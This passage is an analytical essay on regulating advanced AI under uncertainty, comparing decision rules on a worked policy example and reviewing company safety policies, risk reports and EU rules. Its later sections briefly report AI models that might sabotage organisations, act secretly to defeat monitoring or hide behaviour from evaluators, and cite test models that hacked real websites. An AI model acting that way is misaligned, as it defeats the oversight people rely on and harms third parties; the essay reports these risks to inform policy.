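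Some opponents of AI regulation prefer an "innovation principle", under which companies can develop new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto calls one version of this principle a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle. He proposes comparing the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. When neither is much larger than the other, regulators should wait and monitor, perhaps through a limited trial. This is a sensible compromise, but the expected costs depend on probabilities, so it doesn't avoid the dispute about what those probabilities are.

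### A legal duty of precaution

Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has four main steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to areas such as public health.
2. Experts' warnings about AI meet its threshold of serious or irreversible damage.
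3. The principle requires states to act, and doesn't merely permit them to. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, for example, an international tribunal said that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The human right to life also requires states to protect people from threats created by private companies, and human rights courts can hear complaints when they fail to do so.

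Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to have to show that their products are safe, but they admit that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach in a river treaty didn't reverse the burden of proof. A World Trade Organization panel had noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law.

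The weaker legal claim, that the principle permits precautions, is easier to defend. It could help a country justify restrictions on AI if another country challenged them under trade law. Even if a duty exists, the Rio wording limits it to "cost-effective measures". Druzin and colleagues take this to mean that a state must find the cheapest way to reach a safety goal, but need not show that the benefits exceed the costs. On that reading, the law doesn't set the level of safety to aim for, and a state could claim to have done its duty with either a testing requirement or a ban.

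### Learning from use

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Howell argues that regulators can't prevent harms they can't foresee. Generative AI keeps adapting, and people use it in complicated, poorly understood social systems, so she considers some harm inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance, because she thinks these would discourage innovation less.

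Responding to harms after they happen works when the harms are limited and happen repeatedly. If an AI system gives bad medical advice, courts can compensate the patients, insurers can raise the developer's premiums, and other developers can learn from the mistake. This doesn't work for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate and no insurer to pay. Permanent loss of control might also leave people unable to apply what they had learned.

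Howell's approach could still help prevent the worst outcomes if smaller disasters came first and revealed the same weaknesses, but nobody can guarantee that such a warning will come in time.

Howell's argument is more persuasive against detailed safety rules than against any regulation in advance. Regulators who can't predict how a system will fail can't write a rule against that failure, but they can still limit how many people use a new system at first, or require its developer to be able to shut it down.

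## Decision rules compared on one policy choice

A government could let companies keep developing AI but retain the power to stop them, as a compromise between carrying on and halting. Whether this is the right choice depends partly on the decision rule the government uses. The example below uses invented values for three options, depending on whether advanced AI turns out to be safe or dangerous.

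| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new restrictions | 100 | −1000 |
| Conditional development, with testing and the power to stop | 90 | −80 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Testing lowers the payoff by 10 if AI is safe and prevents most of the damage if it is dangerous. Halting avoids all the damage and gives up all the benefits.

Of any two options, each is better in one column, so none is an obvious mistake. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing between such options the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski agree in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which quotes the remark that cases with a single best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

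### What each rule chooses

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected values are:

Proceed: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

Conditional: 90(1 − p) − 80p = 90 − 170p

Halt: 0

Proceeding is best if p is below 10/930, or about 1.1%. Conditional development is best from there up to 90/170, or about 53%, and halting is best above that. Two people who put p at 2% and 50% should therefore both choose conditional development.

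Maximin ignores p. The worst outcomes are −1000, −80 and 0, so the government halts.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available outcome is smallest. The regret of option a in situation s is

R(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

where b covers every available option. If AI is safe, the best available outcome is 100. If it is dangerous, the best is 0.

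| | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Conditional | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The government therefore chooses conditional development. Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, the government counts the 100 it would lose by halting safe AI. A halt has no drawback under maximin because its worst outcome is 0.

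If the government treats both outcomes as equally likely, the expected values are −450, 5 and 0. Conditional development again has the highest, but only by 5.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a mixture of its best and worst outcomes:

H(a) = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. When α is 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and when α is 1 it is maximax, which ranks options only by their best outcomes. Sunstein thinks maximax can be reasonable when two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside. In this example, the government halts if α is below 47%, proceeds if it is above about 99%, and chooses conditional development in between. Setting α at 90% has the same effect here as setting p at 10%, so these are the expected-value thresholds subtracted from 100%. Someone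 who uses the Hurwicz rule to avoid choosing a probability therefore still chooses one, without having to give evidence for it.

Other rules use a range of probabilities. Under maxmin expected utility with a range of 0.1% to 30%, every option does worst at 30%, where the expected values are −230 for proceeding, 39 for conditional development and 0 for halting, so the government chooses conditional development. If the range reaches 60%, conditional development falls to −12 and the government halts.

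E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. When the set runs from 0.1% to 30%, it permits proceeding and conditional development but excludes halting. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, call E-admissibility the Liberal norm and compare it with a Conservative norm, which permits an option only if it is best for every probability in the set. No option meets that condition here, so the Conservative norm would forbid all three, although the government must choose one.

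| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Proceed if p is below 1.1%, Conditional up to 53%, Halt above that |
| Maximin | Halt |
| Minimax regret | Conditional |
| Equal probabilities | Conditional |
| Hurwicz | Halt if α is below 47%, Conditional up to 99%, Proceed above that |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.1% to 30% | Conditional |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.1% to 60% | Halt |
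| E-admissibility, p from 0.1% to 30% | Proceed or Conditional |
| E-admissibility, p from 0.1% to 60% | Any of the three |

### How far the payoffs decide the result

Conditional development does well mainly because its payoffs are so favourable. Suppose testing either stops a dangerous system in time, with no loss, or fails and leads to the full loss of 1000. A payoff of −80 then means that testing works 92% of the time. That is a strong assumption about systems that don't exist yet, and the results of two of the rules depend on the figure being close to 92%.

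| Rule | How often testing must work for Conditional to beat Halt |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 91% |
| Minimax regret | 90% |
| Maxmin expected utility, p from 0.1% to 30% | 79% |
| Expected value, p = 10% | 19% |

If testing worked 85% of the time, a government using minimax regret would halt. Two governments using this rule could therefore choose opposite policies because they disagreed slightly about how often testing works.

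The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. A loss of 1000 is only ten times the benefit of safe AI. If the loss were 10,000 and testing still worked 92% of the time, conditional development would be worth −800 if AI is dangerous. Its largest regret would be 800, compared with 100 for halting. A government maximising expected value would halt if p were above about 10%.

The payoffs also favor halting by setting its value at 0 whatever happens. If halting were worth −100 when AI is safe, perhaps because it caused a recession, even maximin would lead the government to choose conditional development, whose worst outcome is −80. A halt might also fail, for example because a rival country kept building. If it failed as often as testing does, halting would be worth 0 with safe AI and −80 with dangerous AI. Conditional development would then be better in the first case and equally good in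 the second, so there would be no reason to halt.

### Adding an option that nobody chooses

An adviser can change which option minimax regret selects without saying anything new about AI. Suppose the adviser adds a fourth option, dismantling advanced computing worldwide. This is worth −1000 if AI is safe and 150 if AI is dangerous, perhaps because it would also remove some other threats.

| | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
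|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1150 | 1150 |
| Conditional | 10 | 230 | 230 |
| Halt | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Dismantle | 1100 | 0 | 1100 |

The government doesn't dismantle anything, but it now halts. The best outcome with dangerous AI has risen from 0 to 150, so every other option has 150 more regret in that column. This raises the largest regret of conditional development from 80 to 230. Halting's largest regret was 100, in the other column, so it rises only to 150. An added option worth just over 20 with dangerous AI would have changed the choice.

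People who want to proceed can do the same by adding an all-out race with no safety work, worth 1100 if AI is safe and −3000 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets would then be 1010 for conditional development, 1100 for halting and 1000 for proceeding, so the government would proceed.

Decision theorists call this menu dependence. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses shouldn't affect the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of Ida, a player who minimises regret and considers three of her four moves equally good. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other. This never happens under maxmin expected utility, because that rule scores each option without reference to the rest.

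According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), menu dependence is very widespread under minimax regret, but adding an option that isn't chosen can't change the decision if some existing option is at least as good as it in every situation. To manipulate the decision, the adviser therefore has to add an option that beats all the others in at least one situation. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a similar restriction into a newer version of the rule, designed so that people don't abandon their plans once they see the data.

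The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to menu dependence in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option shouldn't influence the choice among the others. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that Chernoff gave no further argument, and that menu dependence never leads anyone to choose an option that is worse than another in every respect. He considers this enough to keep the rule. This defence is fair for a doctor choosing between known treatments, but less convincing for AI policy, where the people who draw up the list of options often have a preferred answer.

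The other rules have their own weaknesses. If a government gives every outcome equal probability, someone can change its decision by splitting "dangerous" into "sudden disaster" and "gradual loss of control". This raises the probability of danger from a half to two-thirds and lowers the expected value of conditional development from 5 to −23, so the government halts. Under maximin, an opponent of halting can reverse the decision to halt by adding a war over enforcement, with a loss of 90, to the possible results of a halt.

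### Outcomes missing from the list

AI might also turn out in some way that nobody has listed. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, which Dominitz and Manski completed in November 2026, extends minimax regret to cover this. It again groups the unforeseen outcomes into one unlisted outcome, r, with its own weight, and it also gives each listed outcome a weight from 0 to 1. The weights aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. The largest weighted regret of option a is the greater of

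- the highest value of μ(s) × R(a, s) among the listed outcomes
- μ(r) × B(a)

where μ is the weight and B(a) is the most by which option a could fall short of the best option in the unlisted outcome.

Suppose "safe" and "dangerous" each have a weight of 1 and the unlisted outcome has a weight of 0.2. The largest weighted regret of conditional development stays at 80 unless a surprise could make it more than 400 worse than the best option, and it reaches halting's 100 only at 500. If a surprise could do even more damage under a halt, for example by starting a war, the government would still choose conditional development.

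This is better than a general warning about unknown unknowns, because people have to say how bad a surprise could be under each policy. But someone still has to choose the 0.2 and the 500. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out whether real decision-makers can supply such weights. The government's decision also depends on the weights given to the listed outcomes. If "safe" had a weight below 0.8 and "dangerous" kept its weight of 1, the government would halt.

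Dominitz and Manski tried weighting maximin in the same way, but it worked poorly because giving an outcome more weight could move the choice away from the option that was best in that outcome.

They also show how minimax regret can use a range of probabilities. Suppose a doctor must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. Monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if they are ill, while treatment is worth 0.8 either way, so treatment is better if the chance of illness is above 20%. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, monitoring could be at most 0.2 worse than treatment, and treatment at most 0.1 worse than monitoring, so minimax regret selects treatment. With two options, minimax regret gives the same choice as acting on the midpoint of the range, here 25%.

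In the AI example, with p from 0.1% to 60%, the expected value of conditional development is never more than 12 below that of the best option, while halting can be 99 below and proceeding 560 below. A government using minimax regret therefore stays with conditional development, though it would halt under maxmin expected utility. This is because maxmin expected utility uses only the 60% end of the range, while minimax regret also includes what a halt would lose if the danger were small.

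### Breakeven analysis

Breakeven analysis finds the value of an unknown quantity at which two options are equally good, so that people only have to judge which side of that value the evidence supports. In the example, the breakeven probability is 1.1% between proceeding and conditional development, and 53% between conditional development and halting. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 30% can rule out halting without narrowing the range, but can't rule out proceeding because the range includes probabilities on both sides of 1.1%.

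Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie, but the regulation is worth having because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. Similarly, regulators shouldn't ban a technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

The method gives no answer when the ranges overlap too much, as in Sunstein's example of a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

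Even when breakeven analysis doesn't settle the choice, it shows what people must believe to defend their position. With these payoffs, a supporter of halting who maximises expected value must think the danger is more likely than not. An opponent of testing must think it is below 1.1%. Saying that the probability is unknown isn't enough to justify either position. Breakeven values can also be calculated for other unknowns, such as the success rates for testing in the earlier table, and researchers may find it easier to gather evidence about those than about p.

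### The value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a government could wait and find out for certain whether AI is dangerous. With p at 10%, its best option today is conditional development, which has an expected value of 73. If it waits, there is a 90% chance that it learns AI is safe and proceeds, for a value of 100, and a 10% chance that it learns AI is dangerous and halts, for a value of 0. The expected value of waiting is 90, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces this value by less than 17.

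At a probability of 0.1%, the same information is worth only about 1, because the government would almost certainly proceed anyway. At 30%, it is worth 31. If waiting had only a 50% chance of settling the question, these values would halve.

Waiting is most valuable when one of the possible mistakes is permanent, as extinction would be. If people could easily reverse a catastrophe, the government could proceed and learn from the results.

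This argument supports a pause only if people learn something during it. A complete halt might teach them little about dangerous systems, because nobody would be building any to study. Conditional development could produce more information, but there is some risk that the first dangerous system escapes. Delay also has drawbacks that are hard to estimate. Sunstein points out that a regulator would ideally weigh them against the benefits of waiting, but the missing information that makes waiting attractive also makes that comparison difficult.

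Opponents of regulation can also appeal to option value, by arguing that governments should wait before passing laws they may regret. Laws can be hard to repeal, but repealing a bad one is easier than reversing a permanent loss of control. Their stronger argument is that regulation could push development to less careful countries, which might be just as hard to reverse.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet restricting it much. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing and definitions that officials can update quickly. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may be unable to act on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends early measures that governments can scale up and adjust.

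The point about preparation time is convincing and applies to the example. Without the staff and legal powers to stop a dangerous system, a government that chose conditional development would in effect be choosing to proceed. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. Whether a measure is worth it depends on how much it improves the odds and what else the money could buy. Their claim that the burden on companies would be negligible is also doubtful for mandatory testing before release.

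### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making around 2000 for problems where people cannot agree on a model or a set of probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims to improve decisions without necessarily improving predictions. Analysts look for a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is the best policy in few of them.

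Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which David Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology:

1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use.
2. They chose three policies to compare: taxes, subsidies, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possible futures.
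4. They narrowed the analysis to the five quantities that mattered most, and calculated each policy's regret as those varied.
5. They searched the remaining combinations for cases that would overturn their conclusions.

They found that the combined policy could beat taxes alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper at scale or people learned about it by using it. Policymakers therefore knew which facts to investigate.

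A newer climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), finds the best policy for each of many versions of a climate and economic model, tests each of these policies in every version, and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, allowing for errors in the models leads to faster emissions cuts. Dominitz and Manski warn that such studies may still be too optimistic if the truth is worse than every model they include.

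*tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a post on LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios in the same way and designing policies that can adapt as events unfold. A much smaller version using the invented payoffs has 18 scenarios, covering every combination in which p is 1%, 10% or 30%, testing works 50%, 75% or 92% of the time, and halting safe AI loses either nothing or 100. If "acceptable" means an expected value within 20 of the best option's, conditional development is acceptable in 17 scenarios, proceeding in six and halting in three.

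Conditional development fails in only one of the 18 scenarios, where the probability of danger is 30%, testing works half the time and halting is free. A government that chose it should therefore try hardest to find out whether testing works. Knowing where the policy fails is more useful than knowing that it is acceptable in 17 scenarios, because anyone can change that total by adding scenarios. With six more at a 60% probability of danger, conditional development would be acceptable in 19 of 24 scenarios and halting in eight.

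Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem with such counts. Calling a policy robust because it does well in most scenarios seems to treat the scenarios as equally likely, although the method is meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. They think this objection may have an answer when the count is over a set of credences, since no member of the set has to be the correct one. They find it harder to answer when the count is over possible futures, because exactly one will happen.

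Even with a set of credences, the share for which proceeding is best depends on the scale. For the range from 0.1% to 30%, that share is about 3% if we measure in percentage points. It is about 42% if we give every tenfold increase the same weight, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a policy should be acceptable in many cases instead of best in many cases. They compare the two approaches to voting systems in which each probability in the set is a voter. If voters can support only their favourite, similar options split the vote. Over the full range from 0 to 100%, conditional development is best for 52% of probabilities and halting for 47%. Suppose the government adds a stricter version of conditional development, worth 80 if AI is safe and −60 if it is dangerous. The two versions are then best for 32% and 24% of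 probabilities, and halting wins with 43%, although some form of conditional development is better than halting for most probabilities.

If each voter can instead approve every acceptable option, the two versions no longer take votes from each other. But the result then depends on how "acceptable" is defined. Halting is never acceptable if the minimum expected value is 20, but if the minimum is 0, it is acceptable at every probability and wins. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how small a regret has to be to count as small, and they argue against defining "acceptable" by regret. Such a definition would also bring back menu dependence.

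### Strengths and weaknesses of the rules

A useful rule for AI policy should use the available evidence, lead to a decision, and be hard to manipulate by changing the list of options or outcomes.

| Rule | Uses evidence about the danger's probability | Leads to one choice | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes, as a single number | Yes | Choosing a convenient probability |
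| Maximin | No | Yes | Adding a worse outcome |
| Minimax regret | Only if applied to a range of probabilities | Yes | Adding an option |
| Equal probabilities | No | Yes | Splitting an outcome |
| Hurwicz | No | Yes | Choosing a convenient α |
| Maxmin expected utility | Yes, as a range | Yes | Widening the range |
| E-admissibility | Yes, as a range | Often not | Widening the range |
| Robust decision making | Yes, through the choice of scenarios | Not always | Adding scenarios or moving the standard |

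Maximin, equal probabilities and basic minimax regret all ignore evidence about the probability, so they are hard to defend when such evidence exists. Expected value makes the fullest use of evidence, but it requires a probability estimate that a sceptic need not accept.

Maxmin expected utility ranks policies by their expected utility at the worst end of the probability range. In the example, raising the top of the range from 52% to 54% changes which policy it selects, even if the rest of the evidence points to a much lower figure. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a rule like this ignores moderate probabilities. If two policies do equally badly at the extreme, the rule treats them as equal even when one does far better everywhere else.

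Minimax regret over a range of probabilities is a better compromise, because it counts both the damage from dangerous AI and the benefits lost in a halt. Menu dependence remains a problem, but people can check for it by removing each rejected option in turn to see whether the choice changes. If it does, they should explain why the rejected option belongs on the list.

E-admissibility is most useful for ruling out options. In the example, it rules out halting for anyone whose range stops at 30%, but leaves proceeding and conditional development. A government could then choose between those two by asking which is easier to reverse. The government can drop the testing requirement later if AI proves safe, but if it proceeds and AI proves dangerous, it may be too late to start testing.

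## Rules that companies and governments use without an agreed probability

Companies and governments have adopted rules for dangerous AI, although people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Most of these rules replace that probability with something people can check sooner, usually what a model can do.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four. They cover AI that could:

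- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself

None of these rules requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Once a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a "strong argument" for safety. For weapons, this means arguing that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The developer therefore has to consider probability after the threshold is crossed, but without giving a number.

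Setting a threshold also involves a rough judgement about probability. The precaution in the earlier example costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. Suppose a model that can't help anyone make a weapon has a 0.1% chance of leading to disaster, and a model that can help has a chance between 10% and 40%. The company should then take the precaution only for the second model, so it only needs to test whether a model has this ability. But if the range for the second model were 1% to 40%, finding the ability wouldn't settle whether to take the precaution, because the risk could be above or below 5%.

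In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because risk is harder to measure than capability. Anthropic sets its capability thresholds without publishing an acceptable level of risk, so outsiders can't tell whether those thresholds are too high or too low.

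A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and new weapons between its first two risk reports of 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz expects any leading company that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. If he is right, the people in charge follow their own judgement rather than the thresholds.

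A company's promise about what it will do at a threshold may depend on its competitors. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it had a strong argument for safety. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading labs in several countries stopped too.

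This applies the sceptics' point, that restraint can increase the total risk, to one company. The point may be correct, but it depends on a forecast of how rivals would behave, and a company in a race has a financial reason to believe it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. Its paper *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

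### Meeting a threshold by expectation

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, which means two years' normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. For the second way, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

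On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

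Counting expectations makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for observations may act too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed one acceleration only after it occurred.

The observed evidence was also close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

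On the day it released this review, METR also published an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

Anthropic is therefore following something like the weak precautionary principle, under which incomplete evidence doesn't justify delaying precautions. But its announcement implies very little about the probability of catastrophe, since someone could agree that progress will double and put that probability at 1% or 50%.

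Expectations are also hard for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic didn't identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Under Anthropic's policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full external review if it covers a model that crosses this threshold. It isn't obvious whether that requirement applies when the threshold is met by a forecast and no particular model has crossed it.

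### What "low" means in a company risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risks from the company's own models. It rates sabotage by AI and the production of known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and new types of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no probability for any of them.

Anthropic has explained terms such as "very low" risk mainly with other words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company as using "very low but not negligible" to mean that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. A reader would need to know what "significant" means to tell how low "very low" is.

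In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about 50% or more of its existing value. A 50% increase would raise a probability of 0.1% to 0.15%, or a probability of 20% to 30%. The second increase is 200 times as large in percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't say which starting probability is closer to its view.

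Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more systematic. It treats the risk from misaligned AI as an expected harm, which it divides into several types of misalignment. For each type,

risk = P(misalignment) × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards don't prevent

The company then argues for each factor in words. For example, it considers undetected severe misalignment across a wide range of situations "very unlikely", and thinks people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" means 5% and people fail to prevent the harm 40% of the time, the chance of catastrophic harm is at most 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% and people fail 20% of the time, the chance is at most 0.02%. Both readings fit the company's words, though the first upper limit is 100 times the second.

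The factors may also go wrong together. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably cannot plan or act secretly in ways that defeat the company's monitoring. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

Mowshowitz agrees with several of the conclusions but doubts that Anthropic would notice bad behaviour. He points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

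Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the reasoning Mowshowitz quotes, the individual claims supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines how likely harm is with how good the evidence is, which Keynes wanted to keep separate. A reader can't tell from the rating alone whether the danger has grown or confidence has fallen.

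Outside reviewers have agreed with ratings while criticising the case for them. In its review of the February section on automated research, METR (2026) accepted the rating of "very low" but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In a separate review of sabotage risk, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence that harm isn't frequent, but it does little to rule out rare harm, and it isn't available before a model's release.

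Anthropic also uses its ratings to justify going ahead. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. This is a claim about expected value, which depends on a probability that the ratings don't specify. If the catastrophe were extinction, a "low" risk of one in 1,000 would mean a thousand times as many expected deaths as a "low" risk of one in a million.

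### Numerical limits

Some critics want an explicit maximum risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he described as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that companies admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

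In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark asked companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant after Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test once he had estimated the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million.

Nuclear and aviation regulators do use such numbers. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year is 10,000 times stricter than the core-damage benchmark, but losing control of AI could be far worse than a meltdown. If it killed everyone, even that level of risk would mean 80 expected deaths a year.

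Nobody could show from experience that an AI system meets this limit. People would need about 300 million years without a failure to be 95% confident that the annual risk is below one in 100 million, by the same formula that bounds the natural risk of extinction.

Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by measuring how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculating how often enough of them would fail together. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a system that might deceive its testers. Model error is a problem here too. Suppose a company argues that its system meets Russell's limit, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then at least one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

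With present methods, a legal limit of one in 100 million would work as a ban, and its supporters and opponents both know that no company could comply. People who want a ban may think this is right, because it puts the burden on whoever creates the danger, but they should defend the limit as a ban. Companies could meet a requirement to publish an estimate and the reasoning behind it, and this would at least show what they mean by "low".

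### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but its strictest duties for general-purpose models depend first on a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights.

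The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the probability and severity of each, but they can use words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact.

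Signatories must also set their own risk tiers, defined at least partly by capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, they can't simply proceed.

Under the code, a developer that can't estimate a likelihood isn't excused from acting. The code invokes the precautionary principle where the data don't allow a complete assessment, and calls for companies to consider where research is heading when they identify risks. Poorer evidence should lead to a wider safety margin. The code is more demanding than Anthropic's policy because its requirements don't depend on competitors agreeing. Its weakness is that each company proposes its own risk tiers and safety margin, so two companies with the same evidence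 could reach opposite decisions and both defend them to the regulator.

### Testing, waiting and the ability to slow down

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

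This plan is close to conditional development in the worked example, and it makes sense for a wide range of probabilities if the tests work. The waiting period has option value only if evaluators can learn enough in 90 days to change the decision. If a model can hide its behaviour from them, the extra weeks may achieve little. Someone still has to decide what counts as "risky" training, so the plan only moves the judgement about probability from companies to officials.

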